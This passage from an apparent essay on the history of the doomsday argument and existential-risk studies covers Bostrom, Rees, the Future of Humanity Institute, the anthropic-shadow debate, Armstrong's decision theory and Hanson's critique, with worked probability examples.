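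Unlike the doomsday argument, the simulation argument added a danger to Bostrom's list. If we are in a simulation, whoever runs it could switch it off. Bostrom put this third among the bangs, below nuclear war but above badly programmed superintelligence and engineered viruses. He knew some readers would find it frivolous, but replied that leaving it out would be intellectually dishonest until somebody refuted the argument.

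### Where the 25 per cent came from

Bostrom considered whether people's intuitions about the future are biased. He called one possible distortion the good-story bias. Films about people fighting off a robot invasion are more common than films in which everybody suddenly dies, which would be no fun to watch. If we judge plausibility by what is familiar, we will underrate the dull ways to die out. He also cited studies of overconfidence. In one survey, almost half of the sociologists expected to become one of the top ten in their field, and 94 per cent thought they were better at their jobs than their average colleagues. But other research suggested that the public overestimates many health risks, so he called the evidence ambiguous and drew no firm conclusion about existential risk.

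Bostrom's "subjective opinion" was that it would be misguided to put the probability of an existential disaster below 25 per cent, and that the best estimate might be considerably higher. He said the indirect arguments together added important constraints to what we can learn from considering the technologies themselves, but that he had no room for the details. He gave no calculation and no separate probabilities for the dangers.

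Bostrom's remarks on each argument show roughly what his estimate of existential risk rests on. He thought that the Great Filter gave subtle hints at most, that applying the doomsday argument would be a mistake, and that the psychology of risk perception was ambiguous. That leaves the simulation argument, which he called pessimistic, and the technological dangers, which take up most of the paper.

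Running Bayes's rule backwards supports this reading. A probability of 25 per cent is odds of 1 to 3. If it already included a doomsday shift of 1,000 to 1, the odds before the shift would have been:

(1/3) ÷ 1,000 = 1/3,000

If Bostrom's 25 per cent already included the doomsday shift, he would have put the chance of disaster from the dangers alone at about one in 3,000. That is hard to believe, because he wrote that shrieks alone appeared to have substantial probability. If 25 per cent was his estimate before any shift, the same likelihood ratio would have raised it to 99.7 per cent, and he published no such estimate.

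Bostrom's figure is hard to compare with Leslie's because it also covers crunches, shrieks and whimpers, sets no time limit and is only a lower bound. Leslie estimated the risk of extinction within five centuries at about 5 per cent before he applied the doomsday argument, and at 30 or 40 per cent afterwards.

Bostrom went on to argue that the greatest risks over the next couple of centuries come from our own activities. Natural hazards have failed to kill the species in hundreds of thousands of years, so they seem unlikely to do so in the next two hundred. But he noticed that this inference uses our own survival as evidence. Even if natural disasters often sterilised planets, we could only find ourselves on a planet that had escaped. We might, however, expect to be more primitive humans, living earlier in our species' history, since few species would last as long as ours has. Whether our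 later position counts as evidence against frequent disasters depends on whether primitive humans belong in our reference class. Although Bostrom had just written a book on the methodology for such questions, he said that the necessary part of it "doesn't yet exist", so he based his claim on direct considerations rather than on this argument, which would have supported it.

### Why study it at all

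Bostrom wrote that existential risk would deserve very serious attention even at a probability of about 1 per cent, because so much is at stake. This reasoning, which resembles Parfit's, led him to a rule of thumb he called Maxipok, which says to maximise the probability of an okay outcome, meaning any outcome that avoids existential disaster. He offered it as a guide to priorities, not an absolute principle.

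In *Astronomical Waste* (2003), Bostrom estimated how many future lives were at stake. As Beard and Torres report his estimate, the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes ours, has about 10¹³ stars. If the region around an average star could support 10¹⁰ people, 10²³ people could live in the supercluster every century, and far more if people lived as computer simulations.

Numbers like these make extinction look terrible, and they also make the doomsday argument overwhelming for anyone who puts all those people in the reference class. A single century of that future would contain 10²³ people, against a Doom Soon total of 200 billion, which gives a likelihood ratio of 500 billion in favor of Doom Soon. Even someone who thought early extinction a one-in-a-million chance would have to raise the odds to 500,000 to 1 in its favor. Parfit's reasoning and Leslie's conflict most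 sharply here. Bostrom could avoid the conflict only by excluding the supercluster's inhabitants from our reference class, which he had already given reasons for doing, or by rejecting the argument on some other ground.

### Martin Rees and the even odds

Martin Rees, a cosmologist and Britain's Astronomer Royal, brought the subject to a wide public with his book *Our Final Century*. In a talk published in the New Statesman (2014), he recalled that his publisher had deleted a question mark from the end of the title and that the American publishers had changed it to *Our Final Hour*.

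The 50 per cent chance for which Rees is best known is an estimate of whether civilisation will survive. In his review, *A darker future for our pale blue dot*, Tickell quotes Rees as giving "our present civilisation on earth" at best an even chance of lasting until 2100. Civilisation could collapse and leave millions of people alive, so this is not an estimate of extinction, although the review's subtitle calls it a "50-50 Threat to Humanity's Survival". Tickell himself had more faith in human good sense. In *Our Final Century by Martin Rees*, The Independent's reviewer found the figure eye-catching but thought it was more or less a guess. Beard and Torres agree that it has little scientific value, but credit it with attracting scholars and the public to the subject.

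Rees's reasons for writing the book had little to do with the doomsday argument. In an interview, Vision's *Our Fragile Future*, he said that he had given talks for years on scientific responsibility, arms control and the environment, and had tried to turn his notes into a book. He said he wrote it as a generally concerned scientist, not specifically as an astronomer. In *A planet on the brink of oblivion*, an article published around the same time as the book, Rees (2003) named the technology of the new century as the threat and said that a cosmic perspective sharpened his concern. This puts him in the tradition of the scientists who founded the Pugwash Conferences, although the dangers he described were newer.

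Rees gave the doomsday argument a chapter, "The Doomsday Philosophers". A blog post, *If We're Doomed, it's not from First Principles* (2004), quotes it at length. Rees put the number of people born before us at around 60 billion and compared a pessimistic future, with 100 billion people in total, with an optimistic one in which trillions are still to be born. When he first heard the argument, he wrote, it reminded him of George Orwell's remark that only an intellectual could believe a certain thing, since no ordinary person could be so foolish. But he thought that finding the flaw was "not a trivial exercise", and worth attempting because nobody welcomes a new argument that our days may be numbered.

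That is the reaction of someone who expects the argument to have a flaw, and the argument seems not to have affected his estimate of 50 per cent. If the optimistic future has 10 trillion people, the likelihood ratio is 100, which would raise the probability of the pessimistic future from 50 to 99 per cent.

The blogger thought the flaw was easy to find, and complained that the argument would also reassure us about pandas and tigers, since it is just as improbable that they are near the end of their history. This objection works against any version that ignores other evidence, as Gott's does. In the Bayesian version, what we know about the number of surviving pandas goes into the prior and can easily outweigh the shift toward early extinction. The blogger also thought that an honest version would make us more optimistic as time passes, because every further birth raises the total we should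 expect. That is true, but Leslie's version has the same consequence, since the birth of one person after the 200 billionth would refute the hypothesis that there would only ever be 200 billion.

### How historians date the field

Beard and Torres date existential-risk studies as a unified field from Bostrom's 2002 paper, for two reasons. Bostrom considered threats together, whereas earlier writers had mostly studied particular ones. He also widened the concern from extinction or collapse to anything that would permanently prevent humanity from flourishing. The first difference is a matter of degree, since Asimov and Leslie had also surveyed many dangers at once. The second is a stronger reason, because neither of them had a category for a future in which plenty of people survive but the best possibilities are lost.

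In Beard and Torres's account, the field began with transhumanists and utilitarians who wanted to maximize well-being in a future of enhanced people. From about 2009 it grew with effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with limited resources. More recently, researchers have turned to the complex systems in which disasters unfold. Beard and Torres place themselves in this last group and say they write partly as critics.

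Beard and Torres identify two methods in the first wave of work. One, which they find in both Leslie and Bostrom, is to trace each danger from its cause to its effects to find a place to interrupt it. The other is anthropic reasoning, under which they discuss the doomsday argument and the simulation argument. They say the growth of effective altruism changed how researchers worked. Researchers who thought of probabilities as degrees of belief could make an estimate from even a little evidence, and Beard and Torres think this encouraged them to prefer evidence to "more purely rationalist considerations such as the doomsday argument". But Leslie's calculation also used Bayesian updating, so the change was in the kind of evidence people were willing to put into the formula.

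Two books place the field's origin in a longer history. Thomas Moynihan's *X-Risk* (2020) is a history of how people came to see human extinction as a real possibility, and it gives more weight to the Enlightenment than to the twenty-first century. Beard and Torres cite an article he published the same year to explain why the idea came so late. Émile Torres's *Human Extinction* (2023) covers the science and the ethics, including how philosophers have judged whether our disappearance would be bad. People took extinction seriously long before Carter and Leslie, so their argument can have had a founding role only in the field that took shape around 2002.

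Beard and Torres make one claim that would give the doomsday argument such a role, writing that these anthropic arguments are "widely accepted" within existential-risk studies and that outsiders are generally sceptical. They cite no survey, and the claim does not fit the field's first years. Bostrom wrote in the founding paper that applying the doomsday argument to our case would be a mistake. Rees expected to find a flaw in it. Of the four people named earlier among those Bostrom thanked, only Leslie defended the argument. Hanson had published a critique, Olum rejected it by accepting the self-indication assumption (SIA), and Ćirković soon joined Bostrom in arguing that a better theory might avoid it.

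Bostrom may have helped to create the impression that he endorsed the doomsday argument by writing, in *A Primer on the Doomsday Argument*, that a growing number of philosophers had scrutinised it without identifying any simple flaw. Beard and Torres cite "The Doomsday Argument is Alive and Kicking" as a case of Bostrom developing Leslie's ideas, but in that paper he only showed that five objections failed. The television series Closer to Truth later listed Leslie, Gott, Bostrom and Rees together as contributors to an episode on the argument, which shows how closely it became associated with the field's best-known names, whatever each of them thought of it.

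The claim is more plausible for the simulation argument, which Bostrom did accept, and for the general habit of asking what observers could have seen. Beard and Torres may also be describing colleagues they met around 2020, long after the founding paper.

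## Selection effects in the research of the Future of Humanity Institute (2005 to 2024)

By 2005 existential-risk studies had a few founding texts but no staff or budget. Bostrom secured both that year by setting up the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford University, initially for three years. Sandberg (2024), a researcher at the institute, writes in *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024* that it is surprising it started at all, because academic funders prefer subjects that have a track record and clearly belong to a discipline.

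James Martin, a donor who saw the twenty-first century as a "make or break century" with many interwoven problems, funded the institute through the Oxford school that then carried his name. The school provided £1.3 million between 2006 and 2012 and asked the institute to look out for long-term issues that the school's other research groups did not cover.

### From enhancement to extinction to AI

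The institute's first major project was ENHANCE, a study of the ethics of human enhancement that the European Union funded from 2006 to 2008. The Oxford researchers took the part on improving memory, attention and other mental abilities. Enhancement remained a major focus for several years. According to Sandberg, the institute also gradually became interested in catastrophes that threaten humanity's future and in methods for thinking about such uncertain subjects.

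In 2008 the institute held a conference on global catastrophic risks, and Bostrom and Ćirković published a book of essays, *Global Catastrophic Risks*. Ćirković wrote its one chapter on selection effects, which appears among the general chapters before those on particular dangers.

Artificial intelligence became a main subject of the institute's research almost by accident. In 2009 Bostrom began a book on existential risk, and its chapter on AI kept growing until it became a separate book, *Superintelligence* (2014). The institute hired two AI safety researchers, Stuart Armstrong and Daniel Dewey, in 2011 and 2012. After *Superintelligence* sold well, the institute received much larger grants, including £13.3 million from the foundation Open Philanthropy in 2018, and its staff grew to about 40. In 2020 the Faculty of Philosophy, which administered the institute, froze the institute's hiring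 and fundraising. In late 2023 the faculty announced that it would not renew the remaining contracts, and the institute closed on 16 April 2024.

This history gives little support to the idea that the doomsday argument led to the institute's founding. Martin paid for the institute because of his view of the century's problems, and neither Sandberg's account of the founding nor his chapter on existential risk mentions the argument. The early concentration on enhancement is weaker evidence than it looks, because the institute had only three salaried researchers besides its director and had to take the grants it could get. Sandberg quotes a complaint from those years that seeking academic funding forced the staff into work less relevant than the problems they wanted to study, so the order of topics partly reflects who was paying. The turn to AI is better evidence, since Bostrom made it while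 writing a book of his own choosing, because AI turned out to be a deeper problem than he had expected when he listed it among other dangers.

The doomsday argument may still have contributed through Bostrom, who had worked on it for years before he ran the Future of Humanity Institute. Sandberg mentions that earlier work on selection effects alongside forecasting in his chapter on rationality and method. He writes that anthropic reasoning offers a tantalising hope of reducing uncertainty but is philosophically controversial. Of the key papers listed under existential risk on the institute's final web page, at least three rely on selection effects and none is about the doomsday argument.

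### The date of the Earth as evidence

The earliest of the three, by Bostrom and the physicist Max Tegmark, appeared in *Nature* in December 2005. The longer version, *How Unlikely is a Doomsday Catastrophe?* (Tegmark and Bostrom 2005), took up Leslie's question of whether a particle accelerator could destroy the Earth. A report on the Brookhaven collider in New York had given the usual reassurance that cosmic rays cause such collisions far more often. Leslie had doubted this reassurance because of the physics, and Tegmark and Bostrom doubted it because of selection effects. Even if something sterilised the average region of space every 10,000 years, the Earth's four billion years of life might only show that we were lucky.

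Tegmark and Bostrom looked for evidence that a disaster could have destroyed without destroying us. Such evidence is fairly easy to find for black holes and lumps of quark matter, since Mercury and Neptune still exist and astronomers can see stars more than 10 billion years old. It is harder to find for vacuum decay, because the bubble expands at the speed of light and we could not see it coming, so they used the date when the Earth formed.

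Suppose that disasters wipe out regions of space at random, and that a region lasts τ billion years on average. The probability that it is still intact t billion years after the Big Bang is e^(−t/τ). The Earth formed 9.1 billion years after the Big Bang. If τ were 1, a region would be about 60 times less likely to last that long than to last 5 billion years, so most observers would live on planets that formed early. If f(t) is the rate at which habitable planets form at time t, the formation dates that observers see follow this distribution:

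(share of observers whose planet formed at t) ∝ f(t) × e^(−t/τ)

The time that life takes to produce observers does not matter, because it changes the figure for every planet-formation date by the same factor. Tegmark and Bostrom took the rate of planet formation over time, f(t), from other astronomers' simulations and calculated the probability that an observer's planet would form as late as ours did.

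| If disasters strike a region more often than once in | Probability of a planet as late as the Earth |
|---|---|
| 2.5 billion years | Below 5 per cent |
| 1.6 billion years | Below 1 per cent |
| 1.1 billion years | Below 0.1 per cent |

In "Is a Doomsday Catastrophe Likely?" (2005), Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom concluded that natural catastrophes capable of destroying Earth happen at most about once in a billion years. By the Brookhaven report's figures, potentially dangerous particle collisions occur in nature at least a thousand times as often as in accelerators, so Tegmark and Bostrom put the annual risk from accelerators at no more than one in a trillion.

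Tegmark and Bostrom's reasoning resembles the doomsday argument, since both treat our position in time as a random draw from the positions of observers and favor the hypothesis that makes that position unsurprising. But their version is reassuring, because the Earth formed late among planets, whereas a birth rank of 100 billion is early if humanity has a long future. It doesn't cover nuclear war, engineered diseases or anything else humans might do to themselves. Tegmark and Bostrom said that we still have plenty to worry about and cited Leslie's book, among others, for the details. Leslie was also one of the people they thanked for comments.

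The physicist Adrian Kent, in *Planetary catastrophe risks cannot generally be inferred from the Earth's formation date*, found an error in this inference. If disasters strike planets at a constant rate after they form, planets that formed early and late have the same chance of lasting four billion years, so the date of formation is no evidence about the rate. It is evidence only if a disaster can also stop a planet from forming later in the same place. An asteroid can't do that, and a stray black hole would probably have moved on by the time the planet formed. Vacuum decay could, since nothing would ever form in the region again. The longer version of the paper he criticized credits Kent with spotting loopholes in an earlier draft, and it uses the Earth's formation date for vacuum decay, the case that survives his objection.

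Kent also noted that, on the most cautious assumptions, the Brookhaven physicists could show only that the collisions happen ten times as often in nature, which would raise the limit on the risk to one in 10 billion a year. He thought it "highly contentious" to call even one in a trillion reassuringly small when everybody's life is at stake, along with the lives of all future generations. With 6 billion people alive, a risk of one in a trillion a year means an average of 0.006 deaths a year. Counting the 10²³ people a century in Bostrom's *Astronomical Waste* would make that average enormous.

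Sandberg, Toby Ord and Rafaela Hillerbrand, all associated with the institute, later found a more general problem with very small probabilities. As Sandberg describes it, the chance that a theory or calculation contains a mistake is often larger than the probability it produces. If there is one chance in a thousand that the reasoning behind "one in a trillion" is wrong, the reader's estimate should depend mostly on how likely the event is in that case.

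### The anthropic shadow

Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010), in *Anthropic Shadow*, extended the worry about selection effects to natural disasters such as asteroid impacts, supervolcanoes and nearby supernovae. Scientists estimate how often these happen from the traces they leave. Ćirković and his coauthors argued that such estimates are systematically too low for any disaster that could have killed us, because we can only examine the past of a planet on which our ancestors survived. The anthropic shadow is the set of possible histories that leave nobody to observe them.

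Let P be the probability that a huge volcanic eruption happens in some period, and Q the probability that our ancestors survive one. Two kinds of history lead to us. In the first there is no eruption, which has probability 1 − P, and our ancestors are certain to survive that danger. In the second there is an eruption and they live through it, which has probability P × Q. Bayes's rule gives the probability that an eruption happened, given that we are here:

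P(eruption | we are here) = PQ / (1 − P + PQ)

*Anthropic Shadow* uses the example of an eruption as large as that of Toba, in Indonesia, with an even chance of happening in a million years (P = 0.5) and a one in ten chance that humans survive it (Q = 0.1). The formula gives 0.05 / 0.55, or about 9 per cent. Of a thousand planets like ours, 500 would have an eruption, and people would survive on 50 of those. The other 500 would have no eruption, so only 50 of the 550 planets that still had people would have an eruption in their past.

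The paper divides the true probability by the probability given survival, and calls the result the overconfidence parameter, η:

η = P ÷ [PQ / (1 − P + PQ)] = (1 − P + PQ) / Q

| Probability of surviving an eruption (Q), with P = 0.5 | Probability that survivors have one in their past | η |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 per cent | 1 |
| 0.5 | 33 per cent | 1.5 |
| 0.1 | 9 per cent | 5.5 |
| 0.01 | 1 per cent | 50.5 |

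Q is the probability that humanity survives a given catastrophe, and η is the factor by which the historical record leads us to underestimate that catastrophe's probability. As Q approaches zero, η grows without limit. "Anthropic Shadow" concludes that the historical record should give us no confidence about the frequency of events that would certainly have killed everyone.

The editors of *Risk Analysis* named the anthropic shadow paper their best of the year, according to Bostrom's *Papers related to the Anthropic Principle*, and later researchers applied the idea to nuclear war. Like Carter's mousetrap, the anthropic shadow concerns how evidence reached us. It uses neither a birth rank nor any guess about how many people will live in the future, so somebody could accept it and reject the doomsday argument.

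### Is there a shadow?

Some readers could not see why the *anthropic shadow* should exist. According to a list of posts on the effect, a member of the Effective Altruism Forum asked in 2019 what the reasoning behind it was. The same member, tobycrisford (2022), argued against it in *Against Anthropic Shadow*, while admitting to being extremely uncertain.

The fullest criticism came five months after the institute closed, in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* (Thomas 2024), by a philosopher at Oxford's Global Priorities Institute. Thomas accepts the formula but denies that it shows any bias in the record. The 9 per cent figure is what survivors would see if the true probability were 50 per cent, but geologists need to infer the true probability from what survivors have seen.

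Thomas separates two effects. Long survival is evidence that deadly eruptions are rare, because frequent ones would probably have killed us. But if we take survival for granted, the number of eruptions in the record is evidence that they happen more often than they appear to. He argues that the effects cancel, and that *Anthropic Shadow* considers only the second.

A small example shows the cancellation. Suppose the record covers eleven periods and contains one eruption, and that people survive an eruption with probability 0.1, as before. We can compare a true eruption probability of 1/11 per period, which matches the record, with one of 1/2, which is 5.5 times higher.

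| Evidence | Probability if the chance is 1/11 | Probability if the chance is 1/2 | Which it favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| People survived all eleven periods | 39 per cent | 0.14 per cent | 1/11, by about 281 to 1 |
| There was exactly one eruption, given that they survived | 10 per cent | 39 per cent | 1/2, by about 4 to 1 |
| Both together | 3.9 per cent | 0.05 per cent | 1/11, by about 72 to 1 |

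The second row contains the anthropic shadow, which favours the higher figure, but the first row outweighs it. The combined result of 72 to 1 is the same as for a coin that lands heads once in eleven tosses. The value of Q does not affect this ratio, because an eruption that people survived multiplies both probabilities by the same 0.1.

Thomas also explains why the shadow seems plausible. If you fish with a net that has six-inch holes and catch only large fish, you learn nothing about small ones. We seem to be in the same position, since no deadly eruption could have turned up in our past. But if you know that somebody designed the net to catch every fish in that pond, the size of the holes is good evidence that the pond has no small fish, even though you couldn't have caught one. According to Thomas, our existence after so many periods is informative in the same way.

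Thomas then imagines a Martian called Jill, who studies the Earth's history and whose species is in no danger. She could have discovered that life on Earth had died out, so no selection effect distorts her evidence, and she will take our long survival as a sign that deadly eruptions are rare. A human called Jack has the same records. The only important thing he knows that she doesn't is that he is Jack, and Thomas sees no reason why this should change Jack's view of how rare deadly eruptions are.

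The first row of the table counts only if our survival is evidence, and someone who accepts the self-sampling assumption (SSA) might deny that it is if the universe is large enough. Suppose there are billions of planets like ours, and observers can appear on them only after eleven periods. Some planet will then have observers whether the chance of an eruption is 1/11 or 1/2. Under SSA, the existence of observers therefore favours neither figure, so only the second row counts and the anthropic shadow returns. The self-indication assumption (SIA) removes the shadow again, because about 281 times as many planets have observers if the chance is 1/11 as if it is 1/2.

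The forum post *SSA rejects anthropic shadow, too* argues that the shadow disappears under either assumption. This is right for SSA if the reference class includes people who lived in earlier periods. In a dangerous universe most people would live early, so a record as long as ours would be unusual. The shadow therefore requires a huge universe, SSA and observers who can only appear late.

Thomas would not accept even that combination. He thinks that anyone who knows the chance of an eruption or of a coin landing heads should set their confidence equal to it, and that it would be unfortunate if such ordinary reasoning depended on how many people the outcome would create. The doomsday argument instead requires you to match your confidence to the known chances while imagining that you don't know who you are, then shift it when you learn your place among other people. People who reject the anthropic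 shadow for Thomas's reasons will therefore also reject the doomsday shift.

### Two hundred thousand years without extinction

In 2002 Bostrom declined to infer from our species' long survival that natural disasters are rare, because he thought the necessary method did not exist yet. Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall supplied one in *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction* (2019).

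"An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction" (2019) starts from the same fact as Gott, that our species is about 200,000 years old, and cites his 1993 paper for the idea of using it. Gott calculated a range for our remaining time directly from this age. The 2019 paper instead assumes that natural dangers have a constant annual chance μ of ending the species, so that the probability of lasting t years is e^(−μt), and examines which values of μ would make our survival too improbable to believe. It compares the probability of our survival under each value with the probability under a very low rate of one extinction in 100 million years.

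| Record of survival | Annual risk that makes it ten times less probable | Annual risk that makes it a million times less probable |
|---|---|---|
| 200,000 years (modern humans, Ethiopian fossils) | 1 in 87,000 | 1 in 14,000 |
| 315,000 years (modern humans, Moroccan fossil) | 1 in 137,000 | 1 in 23,000 |
| 2 million years (the genus *Homo*) | 1 in 870,000 | 1 in 140,000 |

They were almost certain that the natural risk is below 1 in 14,000 a year, and thought it probably below 1 in 87,000. Over the five centuries Leslie considered, these limits come to about 3.5 per cent and 0.6 per cent. If the lower limit is right, natural dangers make up only a small part of the 5 per cent risk he gave for all dangers before applying the doomsday argument, but the higher limit would allow them to make up most of it.

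Selection effects could undermine this result, because humans needed time to develop language, writing and science before anyone could ask the question. If that always takes 200,000 years, everyone who asks will find that humanity has survived at least that long, however dangerous the world is. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues tested four models of the delay. In the first, the ability to do science arrives in a single chance step. Even if the expected wait for that step is billions of years, the strictest limit rises by a factor of only about 1.2, and the weaker ones by a factor of less than 2.

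In a very dangerous world, the few species that ever produce scientists would be the ones that did so quickly. Suppose a species typically lasts 1,000 years, and the step to producing scientists takes a million years on average. The species that take this step before going extinct will usually have taken about 1,000 years, so their scientists will find a record about that long. Our record is 200 times longer. The other two models that leave the delay to chance, one in which the step becomes more likely over time and one with several steps in a row, give similar results unless their settings make it almost impossible to produce scientists early.

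Only the fourth model, with a fixed delay of nearly 200,000 years, makes our survival uninformative. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues found this model implausible because it leaves no room for chance in how fast a culture develops. They noted that people in parts of Africa were making art and advanced tools 164,000 years ago, more than 100,000 years before such behaviour became widespread in Europe and western Asia.

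They also checked the limits against evidence that has little to do with our own survival. Typical mammal species die out at a rate of at most about 1.8 in a million each year, *Homo erectus* lasted more than 1.7 million years, and the fossil record contains 18 mass extinctions in 541 million years. Large volcanic eruptions seemed harder to reconcile with the limits, since one estimate has them happening every 17,000 years, about five times as often as the limit of 1 in 87,000 a year allows for extinctions. But such eruptions need not kill everyone, and people in South Africa seem to have thrived after Toba erupted 74,000 years ago.

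Thomas agrees with the limits but thinks the correction for selection effects was unnecessary. The four models take it for granted that humanity lasted long enough to produce scientists, and ask what the rest of the record adds. But lasting that long is itself evidence that the risk is low. Once he includes it, the probability of our evidence becomes:

(probability that science has arrived by now, if humanity is still alive) × e^(−μt)

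The first factor doesn't depend on μ, so it cannot favour one level of risk over another, and the estimate returns to its uncorrected value. On this view, even the fixed delay doesn't bias the estimate. The dispute barely changes the figures, because Snyder-Beattie and colleagues had already found that the plausible corrections were small.

The limits apply only to dangers that have stayed the same or become weaker over human history, so they don't cover nuclear weapons or engineered diseases. For comparison, Snyder-Beattie and colleagues used President Kennedy's estimate that the chance of nuclear war in the Cuban Missile Crisis was between one in three and even. If only one nuclear war in a thousand caused extinction, the risk that year would have been at least 1 in 3,000, more than four times their highest limit for natural causes. They concluded that efforts to reduce extinction risk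 should probably focus on the dangers we create. This is the institute's most direct use of anthropic reasoning to set priorities, and it doesn't rely on our place in the order of births.

### Betting on doomsday

Armstrong, one of the two AI safety researchers, dealt with the doomsday argument itself. In *Anthropic decision theory for self-locating beliefs* (2011, revised 2017), he gives up on deciding between SSA and SIA. He thinks probability is the wrong tool for questions about which observer you are, and asks only what a person in such a situation should do.

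In one thought experiment, a machine creates one person if a coin lands heads and two identical people in identical rooms if it lands tails. Someone offers each person a ticket that pays £1 if the coin landed tails. The two people created on tails will make the same choice because they are identical, so the ticket's value depends on what they care about.

Suppose the price is x pounds and the person wants to maximise everyone's total gain. Buying gains 2 × (1 − x) on tails, since both people buy, and loses x on heads. The two are equal when x is 2/3, so she should pay up to about 67p. If she cares about the average gain per person, she gains 1 − x on tails and loses x on heads, and should pay no more than 50p. The probability of tails is 2/3 under SIA and 1/2 under SSA, so the two kinds of altruist bet as if they accepted those assumptions, though neither has to decide how probable tails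 is, beyond knowing that the coin is fair. Armstrong also suggests that the choice of reference class, which was a problem for Bostrom, corresponds to the choice of whom to care about.

Armstrong also applies his decision theory to Bostrom's presumptuous philosopher, who is certain that the theory with more observers is true. Under Armstrong's approach, she should bet at even odds if she is selfish. If she wants the greatest total benefit, she should bet at enormous odds on the larger universe, but only because vast numbers of philosophers like her would win the same bet there.

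To analyse the doomsday argument, Armstrong imagines an event X, with probability p, that guarantees humanity's survival. The total number of humans will be Ω if X happens and a smaller number, ω, if it doesn't. A second event, Y, has the same probability but is unrelated to survival. You can choose between a ticket that pays £1 if X happens and one that pays £1 if Y happens.

Somebody who cares about total well-being will be indifferent, since each ticket pays £1 with probability p. Somebody who cares about average well-being divides the £1 among everyone who ever lives, so it counts for more in a small population. The two tickets are worth:

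X: p / Ω

Y: p × [p / Ω + (1 − p) / ω]

The ticket on Y is always worth more. With totals of 200 billion and 200 trillion people and a 95 per cent chance of survival, it is worth about 51 times as much as the ticket on X. Someone who believes the doomsday argument would value the tickets in the same ratio, because she would give X a probability of only 1.9 per cent and Y a probability of 95 per cent. The average utilitarian chooses as if she expected doom, although she believes only the ordinary probabilities. Armstrong calls this a quirk of her preferences and concludes that there is no reason to fear extinction more than objective probabilities imply.

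This explains well how two sensible people could bet differently. It is less satisfying for someone who, like Leslie, wants to know how likely humanity is to die out, because Armstrong's answer is that there is nothing beyond the ordinary estimate. He claims to have shown only that people who decide his way can make certain gains, not that everyone must decide that way. He also leaves open how people with different aims should divide those gains.

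Armstrong's result removes the conflict between Parfit's reasoning and Leslie's for many people who study extinction. Those who think extinction would be terrible because it would prevent an enormous number of happy lives are mostly adding up well-being, and in Armstrong's theory people who do this have no reason to act as if the doomsday argument were true.

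## The argument on the rationalist blogs (2006 to 2015)

In November 2006 the economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky started Overcoming Bias, a blog about how to reason better, with support from the Future of Humanity Institute. Yudkowsky had co-founded the Singularity Institute, a small organisation that worked on how to build a superintelligent machine without disaster. In 2009 he moved his writing to LessWrong, a site where readers could also publish posts. The people who gathered around the two sites called themselves rationalists.

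Hanson, Bostrom, Sandberg and Yudkowsky already knew the doomsday argument before the rationalist blogs began. All four had belonged to the Extropians' mailing list in the 1990s, and Hanson and Bostrom debated the argument on it for more than two weeks in August 1998. Many Extropians expected machines cleverer than people, followed by a future with enormous numbers of minds spread among the stars, which is the kind of future the doomsday argument counts against most heavily.

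### Hanson's case against the doomsday argument

After spending a day on Leslie's book and a paper by Bostrom, Hanson (1998) told the list that he was "pretty negative" about the doomsday argument (*Re: Objection to the Doomsday Argument?*). He complained that it predicts change, not necessarily doom, since creatures like us might disappear by turning into something else. Bostrom (1998) replied that he suspected this "metamorphosis" reading was a viable alternative to extinction, but that it depended on the reference class. He added that it was awkward for anyone who hoped to survive personally into the posthuman world.

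Hanson soon wrote up his objections in an essay, *Critiquing the Doomsday Argument* (1998). In one example, population grows exponentially until doom comes at a size of 10ᵈ people, and before seeing any evidence we think every d between 0 and 20 equally likely. Today's population is about 10¹⁰, so d is at least 10, and the values from 10 to 20 remain equally likely. There is an even chance that d is at least 15, which would mean the population grows at least another 100,000-fold.

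A defender of the doomsday argument would reply that when a population grows exponentially and then crashes, most people live shortly before the crash, so we probably do too. Hanson agreed that most people live shortly before the crash. But across all the futures in his example, most people also live when the population is above 10¹⁹, and we know that we don't. Anyone born when the population is far below the largest size worth considering already knows that she is unusually early.

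Defenders of the argument also imagined somebody who has forgotten when she lives. Hanson answered that amnesia is not a neutral starting point. Suppose a musician wakes up hung over in a hotel room and remembers only that she is a musician on tour. One musician in four has a lasting career, and musicians with lasting careers spend three times as long in hotels as one-hit wonders. In any group of four, the three one-hit wonders together spend as many nights in hotels as the one whose career lasts, so she should put her chance of a lasting career at a half instead of a quarter.

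Similarly, someone who knows only that she is alive should favour long histories, because more people live in them. When she learns that the population is only 10¹⁰, she shifts back towards an early doom, but only to the estimate she would have had without amnesia. Olum later proved in general that these two shifts cancel under the self-indication assumption (SIA).

Hanson was frustrated that defenders of the doomsday argument rarely wrote down all the possibilities they had in mind, so he did so using four tiny universes. In the first, humans never evolve. In the second, a single human lives and the species dies out, which he calls "doom soon". In the third, three humans live before everything dies. In the fourth, three humans live and four posthumans follow. If you learn that you are a human at the third of five moments in time, you can rule out only the universe without humans, because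 each of the others has exactly one human at that moment. If all four universes began equally likely, doom soon now has a probability of one in three.

The doomsday result requires dividing each universe's probability equally among all the beings you might have been in it. If those beings are the humans and posthumans, the three universes get weights of 1, 1/3 and 1/7, and the probability of doom soon is 1 ÷ (1 + 1/3 + 1/7), or 68 per cent. Hanson's essay gives 72 per cent, apparently because of an arithmetic error.

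| What you might have been | How many there are in the three universes | Probability of doom soon |
|---|---|---|
| A human | 1, 3, 3 | 60 per cent |
| A human or posthuman | 1, 3, 7 | 68 per cent |
| A monkey, human or posthuman | 8, 6, 10 | 32 per cent |
| Whatever occupies any place at any moment | 20, 20, 20 | 33 per cent |

Hanson saw no principled way to choose a reference class and suspected that vanity influenced the choice. People who consider themselves educated tend to draw the line at their own level of schooling, and humans tend to define "creatures like us" to include anything at least as clever as they are. He also thought it hard to justify dividing up the probability this way unless souls wait for God to choose their bodies, since he saw nothing in the universe that singles out intelligent things. He therefore preferred the last row of the table, where "I" could have been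 a rock and asking who I might have been does not change the probability of doom soon.

The remark about souls is unfair to Bostrom, whose self-sampling assumption (SSA) is a rule about confidence and does not depend on a lottery. But the complaint about the reference class is serious, and in *Anthropic Bias* Bostrom made it his own main reason for finding the argument inconclusive. Hanson admitted that his alternative has problems too. It works neatly only because his universes are all the same size, and if you give any probability to a universe with infinitely many humans, it seems to make you certain that you live in one. If nobody could fix this, he would rather go back to ordinary estimates. He concluded that humanity may well face doom soon and that there are many reasons to be concerned, but that the doomsday argument is not one of them.

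### The Great Filter

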